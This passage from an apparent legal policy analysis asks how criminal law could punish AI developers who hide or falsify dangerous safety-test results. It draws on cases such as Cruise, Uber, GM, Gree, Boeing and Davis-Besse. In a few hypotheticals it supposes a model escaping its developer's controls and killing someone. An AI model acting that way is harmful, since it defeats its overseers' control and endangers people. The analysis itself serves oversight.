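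Legislators need more care if they want an officer to report in her own name, because the report could incriminate her. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish a gambler who claimed his right to silence for failing to register for a federal gambling tax, because registering amounted to confessing to illegal gambling. Three years later it upheld a California law that required drivers to stop and give their names after an accident. The law applied to drivers in general, most of whom had committed no crime. AI reporting duties look more like the accident law, since a developer with an alarming test result has usually done nothing criminal. Legislators can avoid most of the problem by placing the duty on the company and prosecuting individuals who cause the company to break it.

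### Federal crimes that already apply

Federal law already punishes many ways of deceiving the government about an AI model. The section numbers refer to Title 18 of the United States Code, the main federal criminal statute.

| Offence | What it covers | What prosecutors need first | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements (section 1001) | Knowingly and wilfully lying to a federal body, or concealing a material fact by a trick or scheme | A federal matter and, for concealment, a duty to disclose | 5 years |
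| Falsified records (section 1519) | Falsifying, hiding or destroying a record in order to impede a federal investigation or other agency business | A federal matter, which may still lie in the future | 20 years |
| Obstruction (section 1505) | Corruptly impeding an agency's proceeding | A pending proceeding that the defendant knows about | 5 years |
| Misprision of felony (section 4) | Concealing someone else's felony | A completed felony by another person | 3 years |
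| Wire fraud (section 1343) | Using electronic communications in a scheme to get money or property by lying | A scheme aimed at money or property | 20 years in most cases |

Section 1001 covers voluntary statements as well as compulsory ones. No federal statute currently requires frontier developers to report their test results, but some cooperate with CAISI, part of the Department of Commerce. An executive who knowingly gave CAISI a false score could be guilty of a crime, even though the company had no obligation to provide a score. Saying nothing would usually be legal. In 2008 the appeals court in Washington overturned a federal official's convictions for concealing facts from ethics officers, because no rule had clearly required him to volunteer them.

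A false report to California's Office of Emergency Services would not ordinarily be a federal crime, so prosecutors would have to rely on state offences. New York, for example, makes it a misdemeanour to file a document with a public office knowing that it contains false information, and a felony to do so intending to defraud the state.

Section 1519 carries a much longer sentence and does not require an open investigation. Prosecutors used it against Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudi Arabia, who created a fake invoice at home in Seattle and emailed it to a San Francisco FBI agent. As The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* reports, Justice Elena Kagan wrote in June 2026 that the offence "is relatively easy to prove", but the court overturned his conviction on that charge because he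 was tried in San Francisco, and the trial must take place where the defendant falsified the document. If an employee of a San Francisco AI company altered a test log at home in Seattle, prosecutors would have to try her in Seattle.

Fraud law can bring the longest sentences in practice. Ramesh Balwani, a former executive of the blood-testing startup Theranos, is serving nearly 13 years for deceiving investors and patients about what the company's tests could do. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in October 2026 (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*). An AI executive who raised money by telling investors that a model had passed safety tests he knew it had failed could face the same charge. Fraud law is much less useful if he deceived only a safety regulator, because he would not have been trying to get money or property from the regulator.

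### Cruise and the sentence it left out

On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its sensors did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet.

Federal car-safety rules required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees summarised the accident on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but technical difficulties kept that part from playing. That afternoon, Cruise filed its one-day report and again left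 out the dragging, although the form specifically asked what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day but did not correct the written report then, or in a later report ten days after the accident.

In November 2024, prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation. The company admitted the charge in a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can drop the case if Cruise complies for three years. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, set up a safety compliance programme, cooperate with investigators and report its progress annually. Prosecutors gave it credit for investigating internally and publishing the findings, sharing some legally privileged documents, and parting with the employees it had identified as responsible. Their announcement named no individual defendant.

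The missing sentence mattered because the form included a question about events after the crash. Without that question, Cruise could have argued that what it did report was true. An AI reporting form would need similar questions, such as what the model's highest score was and how many attempts it made. The case also suggests that handing over the raw evidence does not excuse a misleading summary. A developer that sent a regulator a million lines of test logs with a cover letter omitting the worst result might be in the same position, though Cruise settled before any court could consider the point.

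The criminal case added little to the financial penalty. NHTSA had already imposed a $1.5 million civil fine for the incomplete reports, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, three times what prosecutors obtained. The prosecution did add a formal admission of a crime and three years of supervision under threat of trial.

### Uber's security chief

Joseph Sullivan's conduct is closer to what an AI executive might do, because he kept other people quiet as well as approving false statements. The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025) summarizes the trial record. In 2014 a hacker found a login key in public code on GitHub, a site where developers store code, and used it to copy data about tens of thousands of Uber drivers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating Uber's data security. Uber hired Sullivan,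 a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer in 2015. He gave the FTC a presentation, testified about how Uber encrypted its data, and supervised at least two of the company's official statements.

In October 2016 hackers got in by much the same method and downloaded the unencrypted names and driver's licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan knew that he had just testified on this subject, but he did not tell the FTC about the breach. He and his team tracked down the hackers and paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the break-in as research under Uber's "bug bounty" programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, and did not mention that the hackers had taken data.

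Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, about the agreement. He kept it from the company's general counsel but told colleagues he hadn't. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him of the hack but falsely said that nobody had downloaded any data. Khosrowshahi learned the truth, fired him and disclosed the breach.

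In 2022, a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony. He faced up to eight years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and 200 hours of community service, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Bloomberg Government's *Cases of Ex-Uber Officer, SolarWinds Offer Data Security Lessons* (2026) calls the case the first prosecution and conviction of a chief security officer over information given after a data breach.

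On appeal, Sullivan argued that he could not be guilty of withholding information he had no personal duty to disclose. The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether he had such a duty. Everyone agreed that Uber had one, and federal law treats a person who wilfully causes someone else to commit an offence as having committed it himself. The judges saw no realistic way the jury could have found that Sullivan hid the breach to influence the FTC without also finding that he made Uber break its duty. A prosecutor could use the same reasoning against an AI executive who stopped his company from answering a federal investigator.

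The misprision charge required that the hackers had committed a felony. Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised their access retroactively, so there was no felony to conceal. The judges held that access must be authorised when it happens. They also held that prosecutors must prove the defendant knew the concealed crime was punishable by more than a year in prison. This was easier than usual to prove because Sullivan had once helped to prosecute a hacker. A security chief who paid thieves to keep quiet about stolen model weights could face the same charge. Misprision would not apply if a model escaped its controls without any human offender, because a model cannot commit a felony.

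Sullivan's last argument was that the judge should have instructed the jury on the link, or "nexus", between his conduct and the FTC's proceeding. The Justice Department agreed that the law requires such a link but opposed further review, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026). On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to hear the case, according to its *Order List* (2026). His conviction therefore stands, though the refusal does not mean the justices agreed with the lower court's reasoning.

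### Silence when nobody has asked

Prosecutors could base an obstruction charge on Sullivan's silence only because the FTC already had a pending investigation. Cruise had to file a report and filed a misleading one. But a frontier developer that finds a dangerous capability in an unreleased model may face neither an investigation nor a federal reporting duty.

Suppose its executives lock an accurate test report in a drawer and agree to say nothing. They have not lied to a federal official or falsified a record. They are not obstructing a proceeding, because none exists, and they are not concealing anyone else's felony. If they have not deceived investors or customers, they probably have not committed fraud either. They could know that the model might help to kill thousands of people and still commit none of the crimes in the table. But if a federal agency asked whether any test had produced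 such a result, a false answer would be a crime.

Congress could close part of this gap without creating a new offence. If it required developers to report to a federal agency, even if the only penalty for failing to report were civil, prosecutors could use that duty to bring a concealment charge under section 1001. The FRONTIER Act would probably have this effect. An executive who hid a reportable incident by relabelling it as a planned exercise, or by moving the evidence to private accounts, could then face up to five years in prison.

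Prosecutors would still have difficulty with an executive who knew about both the incident and the duty to report it but let the deadline pass. Section 1001 requires a "trick, scheme, or device", and doing nothing may not be one. A new offence would matter most in such a case. Federal tax law already has an equivalent offence, under which someone who wilfully fails to file a return can go to prison for up to a year, even if he never lied to the government.

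## Reporting crimes in cars, consumer products, medical devices, aircraft and nuclear power

Carmakers, appliance importers, medical device companies, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear suppliers must tell a US federal regulator about dangerous faults in what they sell. Each industry also has its own reporting crime, but prosecutors have used these crimes much less than one might expect. In the best-known car, aircraft and nuclear cases, they charged fraud, false statements or conspiracy instead. Consumer products is the only one of these industries in which executives have gone to prison for failing to report, and the first such sentences came in 2025.

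| Industry | Main reporting duty | Industry's own reporting crime | Mental state | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Safety defects, within 5 working days | Lying to the regulator, or concealing facts from it, about a defect that has killed or seriously injured someone | Specific intention to mislead | 15 years |
| Consumer products | Hazards, "immediately" (24 hours) | Failing to report | Knowing and wilful | 5 years |
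| Medical devices | Deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, within 30 days; 5 working days in urgent cases | Failing to report, or reporting falsely | None; intent to defraud or mislead for the longer term | 1 year, or 3 with intent |
| Aircraft | Listed failures, within 24 hours | Falsifying or concealing facts in safety records (airlines and their staff only) | Intentional | 5 years |
| Nuclear power | Defects, "immediately" | Breaking a safety rule in building or supplying a plant, if this impairs or could impair a basic component | Knowing and wilful | 2 years for a first offence |

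### Cars

Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000, after failing Firestone tyres had killed scores of people, many of them in Ford Explorers. The act's criminal clause, *Criminal Penalties* in the U.S. Code, raises the maximum prison sentence for the ordinary false-statement offence from five years to 15 when a person commits it in required reports to NHTSA, the car-safety regulator. The longer sentence applies only if the person specifically intended to mislead the government about a defect that had already caused death or serious injury. The Attorney General can bring a case only if the Secretary of Transportation asks for one.

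The clause also leaves out the most important report, the notice carmakers must give NHTSA within five working days of finding a safety defect. According to The New York Times' *Laws Hinder Prosecutors in Charging G.M. Employees in Ignition Defect*, industry lobbyists persuaded Congress to attach only civil penalties to that duty, and defeated at least three attempts to add stronger criminal punishment to federal legislation. A carmaker that knowingly misses the deadline but doesn't lie is therefore in much the same position as an AI developer that misses a deadline in California. Such cases usually end in a settlement. For example, the child-seat maker Diono agreed to a $500,000 civil penalty over a late recall and missing reports, according to NHTSA's list of penalties.

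The TREAD Act has a safe harbour for people who correct a false or missing report. To qualify, a person must not have known at the time that the violation would lead to a fatal or serious accident, and must act quickly. A missing report has to reach NHTSA within 30 days of its due date, according to the rule as FindLaw reproduces it. The person must also sign a document that identifies each false or missing report and supply the missing information. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023) reports that nobody had submitted such a document since the agency issued the rule in December 2000. NHTSA (2026) was still asking for public comment on renewing the procedure.

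The wording of the safe harbour probably explains some of this. It protects a person only from the TREAD Act's own criminal penalties. A manager who signed the document would be admitting in writing to a false statement that prosecutors could, on the face of the law, still charge under the ordinary offence. She would be taking that risk for protection against a crime that seems never to have produced a conviction. A safe harbour for AI developers would probably go unused too, unless it covered the other offences that the confession exposes.

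Toyota might have been an obvious company to charge under the act. Its cars had two separate faults that could make them accelerate by themselves: floor mats that trapped the accelerator and pedals that stuck. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation* describes how the company handled each. In 2007 Toyota's engineers found that the design of several models made trapping more likely. The company did not tell NHTSA this and negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats but no cars. After a crash killed a family of four near San Diego in August 2009, Toyota recalled eight models and assured customers that it had dealt with the root cause. The recall left out the Corolla, which Toyota's engineers rated among the worst for trapped pedals.

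Toyota hid the sticking pedals more deliberately. It had ordered a new design for American cars, then cancelled the order so that NHTSA would not learn of the fault. Managers passed on the cancellation orally and told staff to write nothing down. When Toyota recalled the pedals in 2010, it told Congress and NHTSA that it had discovered the problem in October 2009, although its engineers had reproduced the fault in a test that September.

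In March 2014 Toyota admitted misleading consumers and paid $1.2 billion under a deferred prosecution agreement. The single charge was wire fraud, on the theory that the company had hidden its cars' faults from buyers. The consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2014) had asked four years earlier whether Toyota would be the first carmaker prosecuted under the TREAD Act. Viswanatha, Ingram and Klayman (2014) explain in *Toyota's $1.2 billion settlement may be model for U.S. probe into GM* that prosecutors used the fraud law to get around the weaknesses of the car-safety law. The case was the first federal criminal case of its kind in the 48 years since Congress began regulating car safety.

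One Toyota employee had warned after a meeting with regulators that "someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told". The judge who accepted the agreement urged prosecutors to keep pursuing the individuals responsible, the Associated Press (2014) reported, but they charged no one.

General Motors (GM) reached a similar agreement in September 2015. Some of its cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and disabled the front airbags. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*, staff investigating airbag failures had linked them to the switch by the spring of 2012, and some supervisors and company lawyers knew too. GM didn't tell NHTSA until about 20 months later. In the meantime, staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the company's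 normal recall process, and GM continued to certify used cars with the faulty switch as safe.

GM paid $900 million over two charges. One was wire fraud, as with Toyota. The other was a scheme to conceal material facts from NHTSA, under the ordinary false-statement law. The concealment charge depended on a reporting duty that had only civil penalties of its own. Congress could expose AI developers to prosecution in the same way, without writing a new crime. The criminal case also cost GM far more than NHTSA's civil penalty for the late recall, which was $35 million, then the legal maximum and about two hours of GM's revenue.

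Prosecutors again charged no individual, although GM itself blamed 15 employees and dismissed them. Preet Bharara, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said that an automaker's employees could lawfully put a potentially deadly product on the market, Insurance Journal (2015) reported. Hiding the problem from the regulator was unlawful, but responsibility for reporting was so diffuse that no single person may have known enough to be guilty. He also cited the need to prove criminal intent. This makes car cases unusually hard, according to the ABA Journal's *Feds face tough laws requiring specific intent in possible criminal case*, since laws on food and medicines allow convictions without specific intent.

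Later car cases followed the same pattern. The airbag maker Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 for giving carmakers false test data about airbags that could explode, and prosecutors charged Cruise with falsifying a record. Of these cases, Takata's is the closest to that of an AI developer lying about a safety test. But Takata deceived paying customers, and an AI developer might deceive only a regulator.

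### Consumer products

The Consumer Product Safety Act requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately when they have information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product is dangerously defective. The CPSC's rules define "immediately" as within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether its information is serious enough to report can normally take up to ten working days to investigate, and it can report without admitting that the product has a defect. These two allowances address much of the complaint that companies must report before they know what happened.

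Knowingly and wilfully failing to report is itself a crime under this act. Until 2008, prosecutors could charge only someone who had already received a notice of violation from the CPSC, and the maximum sentence was one year. Congress then removed the notice requirement and raised the maximum to five years, but no jury convicted an executive of the offence until 15 years later.

Charley Loh and Simon Chu were part owners and senior executives of two California companies that imported dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. By September 2012 they had received several reports that the machines could catch fire, and they knew that they had to tell the CPSC immediately. They did not report the problem for at least six months and kept selling the machines, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure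 to Report*. The eventual recalls covered a larger group of Gree machines, with more than 450 reported fires.

In November 2023 a Los Angeles jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the CPSC, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Corporate Executives Convicted in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*. In June 2025 the judge sentenced Loh to 40 months in prison and Chu to 38. Both appealed their convictions and sentences, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025).

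Prosecutors in this case avoided the problem that Bharara described at GM. Loh and Chu ran small companies and had themselves received the reports of fires, so prosecutors did not have to piece together what dozens of engineers and lawyers knew. The law also applies the reporting duty to directors and officers personally, so the two men could not argue that only the company had a duty to report.

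Gree's American company pleaded guilty to the same offence as part of a $91 million settlement. The settlement also covered two related Gree companies and provided for payments to victims. Since then only one other company has reached a criminal settlement under the act, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). Royal Sovereign, a New Jersey importer, sold more than 33,000 air conditioners with a motor that could short-circuit, and prosecutors alleged a link to more than 40 fires and one death. The company pleaded guilty to knowingly and wilfully failing to report, under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Royal Sovereign Plea Agreement* (2026).

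According to Mondaq's *Criminal Sentencing In Royal Sovereign Case Underscores Staggering Consequences* (2026), Royal Sovereign told the CPSC in November 2010 that it knew of two fires when it allegedly knew of at least 16. The article argues that this false number allowed prosecutors to bring criminal charges. The offence doesn't require a lie, but a company that knows of 16 fires and reports two can hardly claim it didn't realise that fires were reportable, so the lie is strong evidence of wilfulness. The company had already agreed to the maximum civil penalty of $16,025,000, and in April 2026 a court added an $8 million fine. It has since stopped operating, ten years after a woman died in one of the fires.

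Companies that report late almost always pay a civil penalty instead. In June 2026 Daikin agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle charges that it had "knowingly" failed to report a fault in its air conditioners, despite more than a dozen reports of fires, according to the CPSC's *Daikin Agrees to Pay $8.5 Million Civil Penalty* (2026). For civil penalties under this act, a company "knows" whatever a reasonable person taking due care would have known. The statute therefore punishes careless failures to report with civil penalties and reserves prison for people who actually knew and chose not to report, which is roughly the division a legislature would want for AI.

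### Medical devices

The medical device law is the strictest. Manufacturers must report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one if it happened again. Failing to file is a misdemeanour punishable by up to a year in prison, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent or knowledge. If they prove intent to defraud or mislead, the offence becomes a felony punishable by up to three years. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a manager who had the power to prevent the failure can also be guilty.

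Two of the most important cases involved Guidant, a maker of heart devices. In the first, its subsidiary Endovascular Technologies sold a system for repairing a swollen aorta, the body's main artery. The system's insertion device often jammed inside patients. The subsidiary reported 172 malfunctions to the FDA but left out 2,628 others, including some in which patients died. The FDA began investigating after seven employees wrote to it anonymously. In 2003 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to ten felonies and agreed to pay $92.4 million.

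In the second case, Guidant learned in 2002 that one of its implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, could short-circuit and fail to deliver the shock. It changed the design, then told the FDA in a 2003 filing that the changes did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness. In 2005 it sent doctors a "product update" about a similar fault in another model, without telling the FDA that it was correcting a danger. Guidant pleaded guilty to two misdemeanours, for the misleading filing and for failing to notify the FDA of the 2005 correction.

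In 2010 the judge rejected the first version of the plea agreement because it did not put the company on probation. The following year he accepted a revised version with three years' probation and more than $296 million in fines and forfeiture, which shows that even a misdemeanour conviction can be expensive for a company. An AI developer could do something very similar to what the company did. If it discovered a dangerous weakness in a model, it could change the model within days and describe the change as routine maintenance, and the public would have no way of telling.

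Prosecutors in the Olympus case charged an executive as well as a company. Olympus made a flexible scope for examining the ducts around the liver and pancreas. Hospitals struggled to clean it, and it passed dangerous bacteria from one patient to another. In 2018 the company's Japanese medical subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling the scopes after failing to file required reports about infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013, and it agreed to pay $85 million. Hisao Yabe, the executive responsible for those reports, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison.

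Yabe's conviction suggests that a lower mental-state standard can make these cases easier to prove. Prosecutors could identify the person whose job was to file the reports and show that he never filed them, without needing an email in which he admitted breaking the law. But under such a standard, an official can also be guilty because of a reasonable mistake about whether an event was reportable, which is a good reason to keep the sentence short. This risk may also discourage competent people from taking the job.

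### Aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers must report certain failures to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within 24 hours of determining that one has occurred. But aviation's own reporting crime, 49 USC 46310, covers airlines and their staff, not manufacturers, so when Boeing deceived the FAA about the 737 MAX, prosecutors had to use a general criminal law. Under 49 USC 46310, an airline or its staff can be fined for intentionally failing to make a report, and staff can be imprisoned for up to five years for intentionally falsifying or concealing an important fact in a safety record. Airline staff can also report near misses under schemes that protect them from punishment.

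The deception concerned MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any action by the pilots. An FAA group had to decide how much training pilots needed before switching from the older 737 to the MAX. More training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines. Boeing originally told the group that MCAS would act only in unusual high-speed conditions. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, found in a simulator that it now also acted at low speed. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". According to Boeing's later admissions, its pilots did not correct the mistake, and the FAA group left MCAS out of its training report. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019 after MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down, killing 346 people in total.

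In January 2021 Boeing entered a deferred prosecution agreement on a single charge of conspiracy to defraud the United States. This offence punishes two or more people who agree to obstruct the government's lawful work by deceit, and it carries up to five years in prison. It does not require an intent to obtain money or property, so it fits a lie to a safety regulator better than wire fraud does. The executives in the earlier example, who only agreed to say nothing about an unreleased model, would probably still escape liability, because silence is seldom deceit when there is no duty to speak.

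Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but only $243.6 million of that was a criminal penalty. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million went to the families of the dead. The agreement did not produce the lasting improvement prosecutors wanted. In January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel blew out of a MAX in flight. The Justice Department concluded that spring that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate compliance programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected that deal in December 2024, partly because of how an outside monitor would be chosen. In 2025 the department agreed to drop the prosecution in return for $1.1 billion in payments and safety spending. The judge dismissed the case that November but made clear that he doubted this served the public, and the families challenged his decision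 in an appeals court.

Forkner was the only person charged. Prosecutors accused him of defrauding Boeing's airline customers by deceiving the FAA. In March 2022, a Texas jury acquitted him on all four remaining counts after deliberating for less than two hours. His lawyers had argued that Boeing's engineers never told him about the change to MCAS, that his message described a simulator that was not working properly, and that he was a scapegoat for more senior people.

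The verdict makes it risky to prosecute whoever happened to speak to the regulator. At an AI company, the policy employee who answers a government office's questions may know much less about a model than the engineers who tested it. Requiring a technical officer to review the answer before it is sent would make it harder for either side to blame the other.

In December 2020, Congress responded to the crashes, which had killed 346 people, by requiring manufacturers of large aircraft to give the FAA safety-critical information, expressly including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. Each knowing violation carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Congress did not create a new crime, and left deliberate deception to the general criminal law.

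### Nuclear power

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 places the duty to report on people as well as companies. A director or responsible officer of a firm that builds, owns, runs or supplies a nuclear facility must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) immediately if she learns of a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard. She is excused only if she actually knows that the NRC has been told. If she "knowingly and consciously" fails to notify the NRC, she owes a civil penalty, which, adjusted for inflation, now exceeds $300,000 per violation.

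The NRC's rules also cover uncertain findings. A company generally has 60 days to evaluate a possible defect and must send an interim report if it needs longer. Once a director or responsible officer learns that the defect is real, the company has two days to notify the NRC. A manager who distrusts an alarming result therefore has time to check it, but can't keep delaying without telling the NRC.

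Nuclear safety law makes it a crime for directors, officers and employees of firms that build nuclear plants or supply their components to knowingly and wilfully break a safety requirement, if the violation could have significantly impaired a basic component had it gone undetected. A basic component is one that the plant's safety depends on. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone was hurt. A separate provision makes wilful breaches of most Nuclear Regulatory Commission safety rules a crime, including the rules on reporting defects.

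Prosecutors have rarely needed these offences, because false statements are easier to prove. In 2001 the NRC asked the owners of certain reactors to check for cracks in the reactor lid. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to delay the check, and misled the NRC about how thorough its past inspections of the lid had been. When the plant shut down for inspection in early 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water.

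The operator paid $28 million under a 2006 deferred prosecution agreement. Juries acquitted a contractor and convicted two of the operator's engineering staff of making or concealing false statements. Both received probation. The defendants had drafted and checked the misleading letters. The senior executives who gained most from keeping the plant running did not stand trial.

### What carries over to AI

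Opponents of criminal penalties for AI developers can point out that AI reporting laws have existed for barely a year, while these industries had settled standards and experienced regulators long before prosecutors became involved. Congress first required carmakers to disclose safety defects in 1966, and the first criminal case came in 2014. The CPSC was about 50 years old when the jury convicted Loh and Chu.

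The comparison gives opponents less support on definitions. Consumer product law has no precise list of defects, and companies must report when information "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerous. Loh and Chu went to prison under that wording for failing to report that machines were catching fire, a hazard that was obvious without an expert. California's list of critical safety incidents is more specific than the CPSC's test. If a developer knew that a model had escaped its control and killed someone, a prosecutor could explain the duty to report at least as easily as in the Gree case.

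AI test results are harder to interpret than evidence of a product defect. GM could compare its switch with a torque specification, and Endovascular Technologies could count how many of its devices had jammed. An AI developer can count how often a model completes a hacking test, but the count depends on the time and computing power the developer allows, and nobody has good figures for how much a given score raises the chance of a real attack. A prosecutor would therefore find it hard to prove that an unreported score indicated enough danger to require a report, unless the law had set the threshold.

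Governments now have some of the technical staff they need. AISI and CAISI can run demanding tests of frontier models, but neither can punish a developer that withholds a model. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, and the Commission can impose fines. New York's office does not begin work until January 2027. Expertise alone is not enough. The FAA employed capable specialists who did not know what MCAS did because Boeing had not told them, and the NRC keeps its own inspectors at every American nuclear plant, including Davis-Besse. Technical staff help a later prosecution mainly by asking precise questions, because false answers to such questions are easy to prove.

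Another difference is that nearly all these prosecutions followed fires, injuries or deaths. GM's engineers knew before production began in 2002 that a prototype switch had failed to meet the company's own specification, but the charges covered only the period from spring 2012, by which time staff had linked the switch to airbag failures in fatal crashes. No case here punished a company merely for hiding a bad test of a product it had not yet sold. AI legislators worry most about that situation, and the car and appliance precedents offer little help with it.

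Some of these legal lessons apply well to AI. The GM case shows that a civil reporting duty can support a criminal concealment charge. In the Gree and Boeing cases, the two juries that heard wire fraud charges against individuals acquitted on every fraud count, but the Gree jury convicted on the reporting offence. This is limited evidence, since there were only two trials, the evidence in each was different, and companies such as Toyota settled fraud charges without a jury trial. Still, the verdicts suggest that an offence written for the conduct may be safer than a broad reading of fraud law, at least when the defendant is an individual, who may well insist on a trial.

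Frontier developers resemble GM more than they resemble Loh and Chu's import business, because knowledge of a dangerous result may be spread across research, security and legal teams. Making a named officer responsible for the filing, as nuclear law does in part, would help avoid GM's problem. The law would also have to require everyone else to send that officer the results. Otherwise the company could protect her by making sure she never saw them.

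The nuclear offence is the best statutory precedent for a dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone, because it covers what could have happened if the violation had stayed hidden. An AI version could make it a crime for an officer to wilfully withhold a test result above a threshold fixed in law, whether or not the developer had released the model. Engineers know roughly how thick a reactor lid must be to hold, but AI regulators would have to choose their thresholds with much less experience of failure and would probably get some of the first ones wrong.

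## Reporting crimes in finance, online platforms and cybersecurity

A dangerous AI test result may never leave the company's files, which makes it more like a false set of accounts than a faulty ignition switch, which eventually fails on the road where other people can see it. Lawmakers have already written penalties for companies that hide or falsify this kind of information. American chief executives must certify their companies' accounts, British law can require an online platform to name a manager responsible for its replies to the regulator, and a US law on cyberattacks is enforced in steps, from a request for information to a court order. Prosecutors can also charge banks that fail to report suspicious transactions. Under each of the laws in the table, people risk prison mainly for giving false information and much less for giving none.

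| | Sarbanes-Oxley certificate | UK Online Safety Act | US cyber-incident law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Each periodic financial report | A notice from the regulator, Ofcom | A serious cyberattack or a ransom payment |
| Who is personally responsible | Chief executive and finance chief | A senior manager the company names | Nobody in particular |
| Consequence of silence | Outside this offence; other securities laws apply | A fine | A request, a subpoena, then a court |
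| Maximum prison term for false information | 10 years, or 20 if wilful | 2 years | Usually 5 years, under general law |

### Signing for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telephone company WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and finance chief to sign a statement with each periodic report that contains financial statements, certifying that the report meets the legal requirements and fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. According to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*, an officer who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The maximums rise to 20 years and $5 million if the officer does so "willfully". Both offences require the officer to know that the report is defective, so "willfully"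 presumably means also knowing that signing is unlawful.

Despite the section's title, its penalties apply only to officers who sign a false certificate. An officer who refuses to sign commits no crime under the section, although the company's filing would then break other securities rules. But a missing certificate is hard to overlook, since regulators and investors know when each report is due.

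Richard Scrushy was the first chief executive to stand trial under this law. He had founded HealthSouth, an Alabama chain of rehabilitation hospitals that overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. All five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to crimes connected with the fraud and testified against him, and one had secretly recorded his conversations with Scrushy. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him and were blaming him to get lighter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

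Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false. They relied on witnesses who had admitted lying for years. In 2009 a judge in a shareholders' lawsuit, applying the lower civil standard of proof, found that Scrushy had taken part in the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, had pleaded guilty to certifying a false report, among other charges, so one acquittal doesn't show that certification fails. He had worked on the figures himself and could hardly claim that someone had hidden the fraud from him. An AI law modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley should therefore probably require signatures from both the chief executive and whoever runs the safety tests.

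### What an AI executive could truthfully sign

No executive could honestly certify that a frontier model is safe, since a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities may only mean that the testers gave the model too little time or computing power. An executive who signed would either be claiming something he didn't know or using "safe" so loosely that nobody could prove him wrong. A prosecutor would have to show that he believed the model was unsafe, which would be even harder than proving the case against Scrushy. "Fairly presents" has a more definite meaning in finance because courts can consult a large body of accounting rules.

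The person certifying the report could sign a narrower certificate that vouches only for the company's own test records. This would have met many of the objections to California's SB 1047. The certificate should also confirm that the report describes the conditions of each test.

The chief executive would still depend on other people for most of these facts. Large companies deal with the same problem in their accounts by having division managers sign internal certificates. An AI developer could have each testing team confirm its results in writing before the chief executive signs. If he later claimed that nobody had told him about a bad result, investigators could check what he had received. The written confirmations would also protect him if a team leader had lied.

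AI testing differs from accounting because a company can't avoid having revenues and debts to report, but an AI developer can avoid having a dangerous test result by not running the test. An executive could then truthfully certify a short list of easy tests that the model passed. To prevent this, the law would have to specify at least some of the tests or require the executive to certify that the company ran every test its safety plan promised. The second approach is easier to write into law, but it gives a cautious company another reason to promise little in its plan.

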